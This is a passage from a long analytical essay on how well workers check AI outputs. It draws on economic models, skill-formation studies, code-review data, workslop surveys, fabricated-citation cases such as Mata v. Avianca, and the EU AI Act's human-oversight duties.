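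| φ(s) | Chance that she detects an AI error | 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) |
| b, ℓ | Her benefit from success and loss from failure | 8, 6 |
| B, L | The institution's benefit and loss | 14, 12 |
| ξ | Weight the institution gives to her costs | 0.3 |

Running the AI costs nothing. The probability that the task ends in success is then

P = (1 − d)w + d[a + (1 − a)φ(s)w].

The part in square brackets covers delegated tasks. Either the AI is right, or it is wrong, the worker notices, and her own second attempt succeeds. Her expected cost is

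cost = (1 − d)C + d[s + (1 − a)φ(s)C],

because a detected error means doing the task by hand after all. The worker chooses d and s to maximise her own utility, while the institution judges the result by a different standard:

worker: bP − ℓ(1 − P) − cost

institution: BP − L(1 − P) − ξ × cost.

The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which gives her effort only 30% of the weight she does. To save one unit of effort, she would accept a success rate about 7 percentage points lower (1/14). The institution would accept a drop of only about 1 point (0.3/26) for the same saving. Huang and colleagues picked these values to make the model's effects visible, so the numbers below illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate effects in any real workplace.

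### When checking starts to pay

Suppose a worker has an execution efficiency of 0.5, and doing the task by hand takes effort valued at 2.5. Her payoff from working by hand is 14 × 0.75 − 6 − 2.5 = 2.0, while her payoff from delegating without checking is 14 × 0.65 − 6 = 3.1. She delegates because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the higher chance of success she gives up.

Whether she also checks depends on what a detected error is worth. Redoing the task brings a 75% chance of gaining 14 units and costs 2.5, for a net value of 8. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, so checking with effort s is worth

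0.35 × 8 × φ(s) − s = 2.8φ(s) − s.

The first bit of effort raises φ at a rate of 2α, so each unit of effort gains 5.6α, minus 1 for the effort itself. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if α is above 1/5.6, or about 0.18.

With a reliability of 0.1, the return is 0.56 for each unit of effort. This worker does best to accept everything, and she succeeds 65% of the time. With a reliability of 1, the worker keeps checking until the return on a little more effort has fallen to 1:

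2.8 × 2/(1 + 2s)² = 1, so 1 + 2s = √5.6 ≈ 2.37 and s ≈ 0.68.

She detects 1 − 1/2.37, or about 58%, of the AI's errors, so her success rate is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.58 × 0.75, or about 80%. The same steps give the other rows of this table.

| Verification reliability | Checking effort | Errors detected | Success rate | Value to the institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 65% | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 6% | 66% | 5.2 |
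| 0.3 | 0.49 | 23% | 71% | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 76% | 7.3 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% | 8.5 |
| No AI, any reliability | – | – | 75% | 6.75 |

Between the second row and the fourth, reliability rises by a factor of two and a half, but the share of errors detected rises by a factor of seven because the better checker also tries harder. Effort hardly changes once reliability is above 0.5, so most of the difference in effort is among weak and middling checkers.

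Until reliability reaches about 0.37, the institution would be better off if this worker had no AI. Ordering the weakest checker to try harder would help only a little. At full effort (s = 1), she would detect 17% of errors and succeed 69% of the time, which is still less often than if she did the work by hand. Her utility would fall from 3.1 to about 2.6, so she would have a reason to evade the order.

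This can happen without laziness or bias, because the worker knows how accurate the AI is and how well she checks, and responds sensibly to both. But real people often misjudge their own performance, so some weak checkers will spend time on checks that achieve little, and some good ones may not bother to check.

### A small improvement and a sudden switch

Checking doesn't always increase gradually with reliability. A faster worker, with an efficiency of 0.8, needs only 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand. Doing it by hand gives her 14 × 0.75 − 6 − 1 = 3.5, compared with 3.1 for delegating without checking. She will delegate only if checking adds at least 0.4 to the value of delegating.

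For her, checking is worth 0.35 × (10.5 − 1) × φ(s) − s, or 3.325φ(s) − s. At the best level of effort, this equals 3.325φ². It equals 0.4 when φ ≈ 0.35, and she can reach that level of detection at the best level of effort only if her reliability is about 0.35.

Just below that reliability, she does every task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. Just above it, she delegates every task, checks with an effort of about 0.75 and succeeds 74% of the time. The institution's value drops from 7.2 to 7.0 and doesn't recover until her reliability reaches about 0.39. A small improvement in her reliability can therefore leave the institution slightly worse off, because it makes delegation worthwhile for her.

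The switch is abrupt because utility in the model is linear in d, so if delegating one task is better than doing it by hand, delegating all of them is best. When Huang and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the amount delegated, partial delegation became the best choice in a range between the two extremes. A real team could also change its habits overnight for simpler reasons, such as a new tool or a colleague's example.

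In this model, the risk comes from people who both find the task laborious and check badly, since they gain the most from delegating and the least from checking the result. A poor checker with low reliability but an efficiency above 0.72 works by hand, so she has no AI output to check.

Huang and colleagues also show how an employer could estimate these quantities, using a clinician from a dataset of chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician was right on all 14 possible findings in 17 of 38 cases (44.7%). The clinician was right in 15 cases (39.5%) with AI, and the AI alone was right in 14 (36.8%). From this they calculate a reliability of 0.108 and conclude that the clinician should work without AI. But this estimate depends on a difference of one case between the last two results. They describe the exercise as an illustration, not a test of the model.

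They also removed cases in which a clinician appeared to override an AI that was right, because the model assumes that workers never reject a correct output. Real checkers sometimes do, and someone with a low d′ who checks harder may reject more correct outputs along with the incorrect ones. Extra effort from a poor checker could then be worth even less than the model implies.

### Better AI, bonuses and other remedies

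In the model, a better AI can make some people's work worse. The fast worker from earlier has an efficiency of 0.8 but a reliability of only 0.1, and she succeeds 75% of the time when she works by hand. If the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, unchecked delegation becomes worth 14 × 0.70 − 6 = 3.8 to her, more than the 3.5 she gets by hand. She switches, her success rate falls to 70%, and the institution's value falls from 7.2 to 6.2. Overconfidence in the AI can have a similar effect. If she wrongly believes its accuracy has risen to 70%, she makes the same switch and succeeds only 65% of the time.

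That loss requires an AI that is less accurate than the worker. Once its accuracy passes her 75%, she can't lower her success rate by delegating, even if she never checks. Many current systems are past that point on routine tasks, and for them the model has a different implication. In general, the first bit of checking pays only if

2α(1 − a)(14w − C) > 1.

For a worker with an efficiency of 0.5 and the highest reliability, 1, this becomes 16(1 − a) > 1, so she stops checking once the AI is right more than about 94% of the time. If the AI is 95% accurate, both the best and the worst checker in the example accept everything. The institution would still like the best checker to check, since she could detect 60% of the remaining errors at the effort it would prefer. Overall success is 95%, much higher than before, but human review no longer contributes to it.

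Paying people for success has mixed effects. Suppose the institution gives the worker one unit of its benefit from each success. Someone with efficiency 0.71 and low reliability goes back to working by hand, which helps. Someone with efficiency 0.5 and reliability 0.1 still delegates without checking, so the institution pays a bonus for the same work.

Huang and colleagues also consider paying people to check. A reward of 0.2 per unit of effort makes checking worthwhile at a reliability of about 0.14 instead of 0.18. That is enough to motivate people who were just below the threshold, but not the worker at 0.1. The employer also has to be able to observe real effort. An employer who can only see whether someone opened the source document would be paying people for opening it, whether or not they checked anything.

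The paper's other remedy is to improve the worker's skills. If reliability and efficiency cost the same to raise, improving reliability is usually the cheaper way to reach the quality the institution requires (6.4 in the example). The worker with a reliability of 0.1 and an efficiency of 0.5 could get there by gaining 0.22 in reliability. She could also get there by gaining slightly more than 0.22 in efficiency, because she would then find it worthwhile to do the task by hand. In practice, the cheaper option depends on what each skill costs to teach, and those costs are assumed in the model.

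Time pressure has the opposite effect. When Huang and colleagues limit the time available, some people who would have done the work by hand no longer can, and those among them who check poorly delegate without checking. An expert with too many of other people's drafts to review may face the same limit, even if she checks well.

### How unequal checking could split a workforce

Skill is fixed in that model, but in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) let it change over time. Effort builds skill, skill helps people tell whether the AI has failed, and that knowledge affects how much effort they make. Aouad and colleagues use "AI literacy" to mean the ability to judge the AI's output, which is narrower than the meaning used so far.

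In a simple case of their model, a person's output is her skill plus her effort plus the AI's help, up to a maximum of 1. The AI supplies a full unit of help with probability q and fails completely otherwise. Before choosing her effort, the person forms an impression of whether the AI has worked, and this impression is right with probability v. For someone with no skill, v is ½, the same as tossing a coin, and it rises with skill. If her impression is good, she puts the chance that the AI really worked at

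qv / [qv + (1 − q)(1 − v)],

which is Bayes' rule. She then makes an effort only if the expected gain exceeds the cost, γ per unit.

Suppose that the AI works 80% of the time and a unit of effort costs 0.5. The workforce has three skill levels, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. People at the lowest level can't tell whether the AI has failed, and everyone else always can. (Apart from the structure, which follows an example in the paper, these numbers are invented.)

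Someone at the lowest level knows that the AI has probably finished the job. A unit of effort would be useful only one time in five, so it returns 0.2 on average and costs 0.5. She therefore makes no effort, and her output is 0.2 when the AI fails. Someone at the middle level sees the failure and supplies the missing 0.6. Her effort averages 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 per task, compared with 0.06 at the highest level. If everyone judged the AI equally well, less skilled people would work at least as hard as more skilled ones because they have more to make up, but here the least skilled make the least effort.

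People move up a level at a rate λ(e), which increases with their effort e, and slip down at a fixed rate μ. In the long run, the sizes of neighbouring groups satisfy

(share at the next level up) / (share at this level) = λ(effort at this level) / μ.

With λ(e) = 0.5 + 10e and μ = 1, the workforce settles as follows.

| | Low skill | Middle skill | High skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 13% | 85% |
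| AI, and everyone can tell when it fails | 15% | 31% | 54% |
| AI, and nobody can tell | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| AI, and only middle and high skill can tell | 43% | 21% | 36% |

Only the last row has two clusters with fewer people between them. People at the bottom rarely move up because they make no effort, while those who reach the middle tend to continue to the top. The AI is the same in the last three rows, so the split comes entirely from differences in people's ability to tell when it has failed.

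Aouad and colleagues prove only that such clusters can arise under certain conditions. The AI must sometimes fail, but it must either be reliable enough that people who can't judge it stop trying, as in this example, or work less than half the time, in which case further conditions apply. The ability to judge the AI must improve with skill, and people must start to respond to what they see at a fairly low level of skill, before they can finish the task without effort. Even then, the clusters appear only for some rates of forgetting and some sets of skill levels. Skill must also come from effort on the task itself, so a firm that trained its staff without the AI would weaken the mechanism.

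The model also assumes that people ignore how today's effort affects tomorrow's skill. Aouad and colleagues tested what happens when people do look ahead, but they tested it for a different result, that more AI assistance can lower productivity. This can happen even with a perfectly reliable AI. More help never lowers output at a given level of skill, but it reduces effort, so in the long run more people end up at lower skill levels. Aouad and colleagues expect the effect mainly for new or advanced skills that people lose quickly.

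Making the AI more reliable can also backfire in their model, much as it does for Huang and colleagues. Suppose someone with no skill can't judge the AI, and each unit of effort lowers her payoff by 0.5. If the AI works 49% of the time, she does the whole task herself and produces 1. If it works 51% of the time, she leaves everything to the AI and produces 0.51 on average. Further improvements to the AI then raise her output.

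### What developers learned

The first link in that chain, from effort to skill, has some experimental support. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete, correct code for both tasks. Afterwards, everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI.

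The AI group scored 4.15 points lower. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. That gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group's score was about a quarter lower, not 17% lower as Shen and Tamkin describe it. The 4.15 points come to 15 percentage points, so the published figures don't quite match. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance.

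The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the part of the quiz closest to checking an AI's code. Developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, which probably taught them how to debug. The trial doesn't show whether the AI group would have missed more errors in AI-written code, because the quiz didn't include any of the assistant's output.

Averages also conceal how differently people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

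| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
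| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged 69%, about the same as developers without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. These results aren't good evidence for the split that Aouad and colleagues describe, though they resemble it, because the developers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups are also tiny, and Shen and Tamkin don't claim that how people used the AI caused their scores.

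The trial's conditions encouraged people to delegate. Everyone received a flat $150 and was told to work as fast as possible. They knew a quiz would follow, but their pay didn't depend on it. Developers who expect to maintain their code for years have more reason to understand it. The quiz also came minutes after the tasks, so the trial doesn't show whether the gap would last.

A much larger study followed people for longer, but without random assignment. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among users on the rosters of two elite international competitions. One possible explanation is that strong programmers know how to use AI without losing practice. Another is that the competitions, which don't allow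 AI, filter out people whose skills have suffered from relying on it. The researchers favour the second, in which elite status shows who kept learning but doesn't protect anyone's skills.

Both results fit a wider pattern. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI improves immediate performance but leaves unaided ability unchanged or lower, depending on how people interact with it. The paper doesn't conclude that AI is eroding skills across the workforce. Experiments are too small to show this, and AI companies' usage data cover millions of people but don't measure what those people can do without AI.

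### Who gained in the field

If weak checkers also check less, AI should help strong workers more than weak ones, at least where the AI makes many serious mistakes. Field trials have had conflicting results on who benefits.

The clearest case of strong workers gaining more comes from Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a field experiment with small business owners (over 300, according to the HBS AI Institute). They gave a random half access to a GPT-4-based business adviser through WhatsApp. The published version of the paper reports no clear average effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse because of the AI, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%.

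The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they put into practice. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, identifies the owner's judgement as the key factor. That judgement is close to verification skill, since an adviser's five ideas are useful only to an owner who can tell which of them suits her shop.

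However, the result fits Huang and colleagues' model less well. In that model, the worker's choices hurt the institution because the two want different things, but a shop owner is both worker and institution. If she knew how good the advice was and how well she could judge it, access to the AI could not make her worse off by her own standards, because she could always ignore it. Her profits might still fall if she accepted lower income in exchange for less effort, but putting new advice into practice usually takes more effort. The weaker owners more likely misjudged the advice. The trial therefore supports the idea that people differ in how well they check, but provides little evidence on whether weak checkers rationally choose to check less.

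Other trials found the opposite. In customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, less skilled workers gained more from AI. Less experienced programmers also gained more in three field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers. Shen and Tamkin report that AI raised output in those experiments by roughly a quarter, measured by the number of code changes and software builds.

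Ease of checking could explain the difference. A programmer can run a suggested line of code and often sees within seconds whether it works. A customer-service agent can compare a suggested reply with what the customer just asked, and the customer will usually object if it misses the point. A Kenyan shop owner who cuts her prices on the AI's advice may wait months for signs that it was a mistake, and even then she can't be sure the price cut caused them. In the first model, even inexperienced programmers and agents have a high α for these tasks. Checking is then worthwhile for nearly everyone, and differences in skill matter less.

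But less skilled workers can gain more from AI even if they never check its outputs. A novice who gets 55% of tasks right would improve by copying everything from an AI that gets 65% right, while a colleague who gets 75% right would do worse. The trials in customer service and coding may have used AI that was better than the novices at their tasks. In Kenya, general advice from GPT-4 may have been worse than what some struggling owners would have done without it.

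Evidence from other kinds of work doesn't settle the matter. Less experienced or less skilled people also tend to gain more from AI in consulting and in answering legal questions, according to Shen and Tamkin's review, though neither is especially easy to check. Aouad and colleagues cite a university debating competition in which stronger students gained more. That fits the explanation based on ease of checking, since a plausible argument is hard to test in the middle of a debate. They also cite research on maths exercises from Khan Academy, an online learning site, where stronger students again gained more, even though maths answers are easy to check. They did so because they put in more effort, which is closer to the second model than to this explanation.

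The trials also measured different outcomes. A firm that counts code changes will record a gain even if some of the code later causes trouble, and a colleague may catch a mistake before it causes any. Nobody reviews a shop owner's decisions, and her mistakes show up in her profits. If the coding trials had measured faults found a year later, inexperienced developers might have looked less successful.

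Researchers could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same AI and task and varying only how easy the answers are to check. For example, an office could give all its staff AI answers to tax questions, and give a random half a link to the exact paragraph of the rules behind each answer as well. If ease of checking matters, the links should help weak staff more than strong staff, mostly on questions the AI gets wrong. Recording who opens the links and how long they keep them open would show whether the people who check poorly also check less.

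## What uneven skill does to teams and to responsibility

In most workplaces, other people have a chance to catch an error that its author missed. The hospital planner who copied 12% into his staffing proposal might send it to a manager, who forwards it to the finance department, which bases a budget on it. Any of them could open the original report, but each has some reason to think somebody already did.

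Suppose a worker catches 20% of the errors in his AI drafts and sends every draft to a colleague who catches 80%. If they miss errors independently, he removes 20 of every 100 errors, she removes 64, and 16 get through. The real number would probably be higher, because two people tend to miss the same plausible mistakes. If he stops checking because he knows how good she is, 20 get through, and probably nobody notices the difference. But once other people rely on her too, she has far more drafts to read. If that lowers her catch rate to 50%, half of the errors get through.

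### More code than people could review

Reviewers at one software company came under this kind of pressure after June 2025, when its chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double engineers' output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the product.

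The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. Software took over much of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
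| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests without a human reviewer grew more than these percentages suggest, because the total tripled. If the 89% held in early 2025, 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human reviewer then. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every earlier 100, and about 99 of those had no human reviewer. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. An approval without comment could mean that the reviewer found no problems after a careful reading, or that they didn't read the code.

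The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, though it should soon have risen if human reviewers had been catching many serious faults. He and colleagues estimate that pull requests reversing an earlier one rose 1.4-fold per developer with AI use, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. Across the company, reversals made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. After an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This is good evidence against the simple story that output doubles, people stop reading the code and the software stops working properly. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or people may not have been catching much in the reviews that disappeared.

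It is weaker evidence that nothing got worse, because someone has to notice a fault before undoing it. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss undetected defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but the data don't show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

A few very high-volume reviewers pulled up the average number of reviews, but they may not have been senior. Open-source software offers more direct evidence on experience. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft-owned projects around June 2021, when the coding assistant GitHub Copilot was first released to a limited group. They compared programming languages that Copilot officially supported with languages that it did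 not. After the release, the most active quarter of contributors reviewed 6.5% more code but made 19% fewer code contributions, while the least active made 43.5% more contributions.

Part of that contrast may have nothing to do with AI. People selected for being unusually active tend to slow down afterwards, while the least active tend to speed up, and the study's main equation has no separate term for this tendency. But this tendency would not explain why the most active contributors reviewed more. The assistant was also far weaker than current ones, so its code may have needed more correction.

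Outsiders can also add to reviewers' load. According to Xu, Medappa and colleagues, the open-source project cURL stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026, after useless AI-generated reports had overwhelmed its reviewers. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, found developers complaining that authors save time while reviewers do the extra work, and that some authors don't understand their AI's output well enough to evaluate it. Sending work back to such an author may not help, since the author is likely to give the reviewer's comments to the same AI.

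### Workslop

Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and at Stanford University coined the word "workslop" in 2025 for AI-generated work that looks polished but leaves the recipient to do the thinking. *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) reports that 41% of the 1,150 full-time US employees they surveyed could recall receiving workslop that affected their work. Managers described redoing a subordinate's project or returning it for heavy revision (Fortune, 2025).

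The other numbers should be read with caution. Niederhoffer and colleagues report that 53% of respondents admitted sending colleagues AI-generated work that was "unhelpful, low effort, or low quality" at least some of the time. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), which covered the research when it first came out, puts the share of AI users who admitted this at 18%. The figures may differ because they use different thresholds for how much bad work a person must have sent to be counted.

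The cost estimate has a similar problem. The Decoder reports a cost of $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 workers. But $186 a month for 10,000 workers comes to $22.3 million a year. The two figures agree only if the $186 applies just to the 41% of workers who received workslop, which gives $9.2 million.

The 2026 article recommends investing in trust and AI skills, and two of its three authors work for BetterUp. People who felt competent with AI and in control of it were half as likely to produce workslop. However, they rated both their competence and their output themselves, and self-ratings are a poor guide to skill. An academic paper on workslop by Liebscher and colleagues (2026) isn't independent confirmation, because the same six people wrote the first BetterUp article.

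A separate study, *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026), asked Microsoft staff what they considered good and bad practice when a co-worker uses AI. Microsoft sells AI tools and employs most of the researchers. The study received about 990 answers in people's own words. In 64% of them, people said the sender should read and verify the work first, and 22% expected the sender to understand it well enough to explain it. About 19% objected to senders who save time by leaving the work to the recipient. Only 5% wanted senders to state what they had checked, although recipients need to know this to avoid repeating checks or skipping what nobody has checked.

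These answers describe what people expect, not what they do, and the expectations can conflict when skills differ. One employee complained that a colleague had used AI to summarise a document the employee had written, and had then asked the employee whether the summary was correct. The question may have been rude, but nobody was better able to check the summary than the person who wrote the document. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that senders who can't judge a piece of work should arrange for someone else to review it and say openly that it needs review.

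Workslop surveys mostly measure what annoys recipients rather than what misleads them. A long-winded but accurate memo counts as workslop, while a crisp summary with one wrong figure probably doesn't, because the recipient has no reason to complain about it.

### Hiding the signs of AI

People who know what AI writing looks like can also make their own use of AI harder to recognise. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 people between December 2024 and January 2025 who worked in fields such as law, accounting and marketing and used generative AI at work at least once a week. A lecturer kept words such as "delves" out of his writing because his university treats them as signs of AI use. Some participants removed such signs because they feared disapproval. Others saw an output that no longer looked like AI as proof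 of their own expertise.

That belief has some basis, because turning a generic draft into a good one takes knowledge of the subject. Xia and colleagues call this "critique" and distinguish it from "concealment", which aims to avoid judgement. But the recipient sees only the final text, and rewriting a sentence can remove the chatbot's style while leaving a wrong figure in place. One worker quoted in *The Fabricated Front* (2026) considers adding a grammatical error to AI-written reports so that colleagues know a human was involved.

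Many recipients use style to decide how far to trust a document. In the Microsoft study, 76 people treated stock phrasing or formatting as a sign that nobody had reviewed the work. A careless sender who hides these signs will therefore face less scrutiny than a careful sender who leaves them in.

Hiding AI use also keeps colleagues from learning. One interviewee used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formulas without telling her. "She thought I was a genius," he said. She didn't learn how to solve the problem herself, or that she might want to test the formulas. A trainee solicitor said it was best not to tell older colleagues that she and others used AI, though those colleagues may be the best able to spot a bad legal argument. If they don't know a model helped with the research, they have less reason to look up every case.

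Some participants didn't hide their AI use. An accountant checked AI answers with senior colleagues, and a human resources officer went through her AI-assisted work with her supervisor. Nineteen interviews are too few to establish which behaviour is more common, and Xia and colleagues recruited only people who already used AI willingly.

### Two failures in public

The earlier example of a legal brief with six invented cases involved two lawyers, according to Judge P. Kevin Castel's 2023 opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the brief with ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. He was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases.

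Schwartz didn't know that a chatbot could make up a case, and he asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real. LoDuca had the legal skill and the means to check the cases, but he trusted Schwartz's research. The airline's lawyers discovered the problem when they could not find the cases. Castel fined the two men and their firm $5,000 jointly, partly because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

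In 2025, the Australian branch of the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report on the welfare system to a government department, for about A$440,000. The report cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Associated Press reported that Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors after the department published the report. He first noticed a book he had never heard of, supposedly by a law professor at his university and apparently outside her field.

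Deloitte's team should have checked the references before delivery, and the department had a chance to check them before publication. Any of them could have searched for the book's title. Rudge became suspicious without searching because he knew the professor's work. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosing that it had used a tool based on GPT-4o, and refunded part of its fee. The firm bore the financial cost, whereas in the American case the lawyer who signed was personally liable.

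Such cases are probably not typical of the errors that people miss. Invented citations make the news because they are easy to prove, whereas a wrong figure cited to a real source can go unnoticed in a report for years.

### Blame without control

The person who signs can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that people who work with automated systems can absorb blame in a similar way, which protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. They received much of the blame, although automation had left them few chances to practise flying by hand at high altitude.

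The argument applies to AI review when an organisation names a reviewer but doesn't give her the time, information or skill to find the errors. When an error gets through, her name is on the approval, so the organisation can treat the failure as hers. It then has less reason to fix the AI system or reduce her workload, and the next reviewer fails in the same way. A developer who silently approves twice as many changes as before is in roughly this position. LoDuca wasn't in this position, because he could have looked up six cases in an afternoon.

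Defenders of named reviewers reply that people check more when they have to answer for the result, and laboratory evidence supports this. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students in a simulated flying task that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students missed fewer events and followed fewer bad instructions than students who were not accountable. In an earlier study of professional pilots by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they were accountable had no clear effect, but those who felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check carefully.

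Both arguments can be right in Huang and colleagues' model of a worker who chooses how hard to check. Blame raises ℓ, the worker's own loss when a task fails. Suppose an employer doubles ℓ from 6 to 12, with an AI that is right 65% of the time and the other values unchanged from the main example. The table shows the effect on two workers with an execution efficiency of 0.5.

| Verification reliability | Errors detected when ℓ = 6 | Errors detected when ℓ = 12 |
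|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |

The better checker now puts in as much effort as she can. The weaker one still accepts everything, because her checking achieves too little to be worth the effort. She loses twice as much whenever the AI fails. Her loss would have to nearly triple before she gave up the AI and did the work by hand.

Accountability therefore works best on people who could catch the error but might not try, such as a lawyer who only has to look up a case. For someone who can't judge the output, it helps only if she can refuse to sign or pass the work to someone who can judge it. Whoever decides how much each reviewer must read should also be held accountable. At the software company, the official target counted merged changes but not how many of them a person had examined. He and colleagues recommend also setting targets for the coverage and depth of review,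 and deciding in advance which changes can go through without a human reviewer.

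## What the law asks of people who oversee AI

An employer can meet some oversight rules by having a person approve what an AI system produces, even if that person cannot recognise the system's errors. Other rules also require the person to be competent. The best-known of these are in the European Union's AI Act, but most of its requirements for checkers do not apply yet.

### Three duties in the AI Act

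The amended AI Act, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, from deployers, which use AI systems in their work. Three of its articles concern the abilities of the people who check AI outputs.

| | Who must act | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
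| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025, in its current wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

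The 2027 date is for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the 2028 date is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, so only Article 4 applies in December 2026. According to MuchSkills' *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4* (2026), national authorities began enforcing it on 2 August. Even after the later dates, the hospital planner who copied the 12% would fall only under Article 4, because summarising a report is not a high-risk use. Many of the AI tools that radiologists use will fall under all three articles, but not before August 2028.

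According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary of Article 14, the overseer should be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret and override outputs, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. The provider has to make this awareness possible but does not have to show that overseers resist the bias, so a warning in the manual might be enough. Awareness may not change what people do, as the airline pilots' response to the false fire message showed.

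Inspectors will also find compliance hard to judge. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to set clear standards for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias.

The strictest part of Article 14 concerns systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement if lawmakers consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

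Article 26 comes closest to a general rule about the checker's competence. It also requires "the necessary support", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, so an employer that appoints an expert but leaves her no time to open the files might break the rule. But Article 26 doesn't define how much competence or support is necessary, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

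### What changed in July 2026

The original Article 4, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required organisations to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a requirement to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy". It also specifies that organisations do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

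Before the change, someone harmed by a reviewer's repeated mistakes could have argued that the reviewer's AI literacy was not sufficient for the job. The employer can now answer that it provided a course. The difference may be small in practice, because the old text set no threshold and required no test, and its phrase "to their best extent" already excused an employer that had tried.

The European Union justified the change by arguing that a strict obligation did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. That is reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menus, but less persuasive for a hospital or a bank. Hospitals and banks will have stricter duties for high-risk systems under Article 26, but until those duties apply they have only Article 4.

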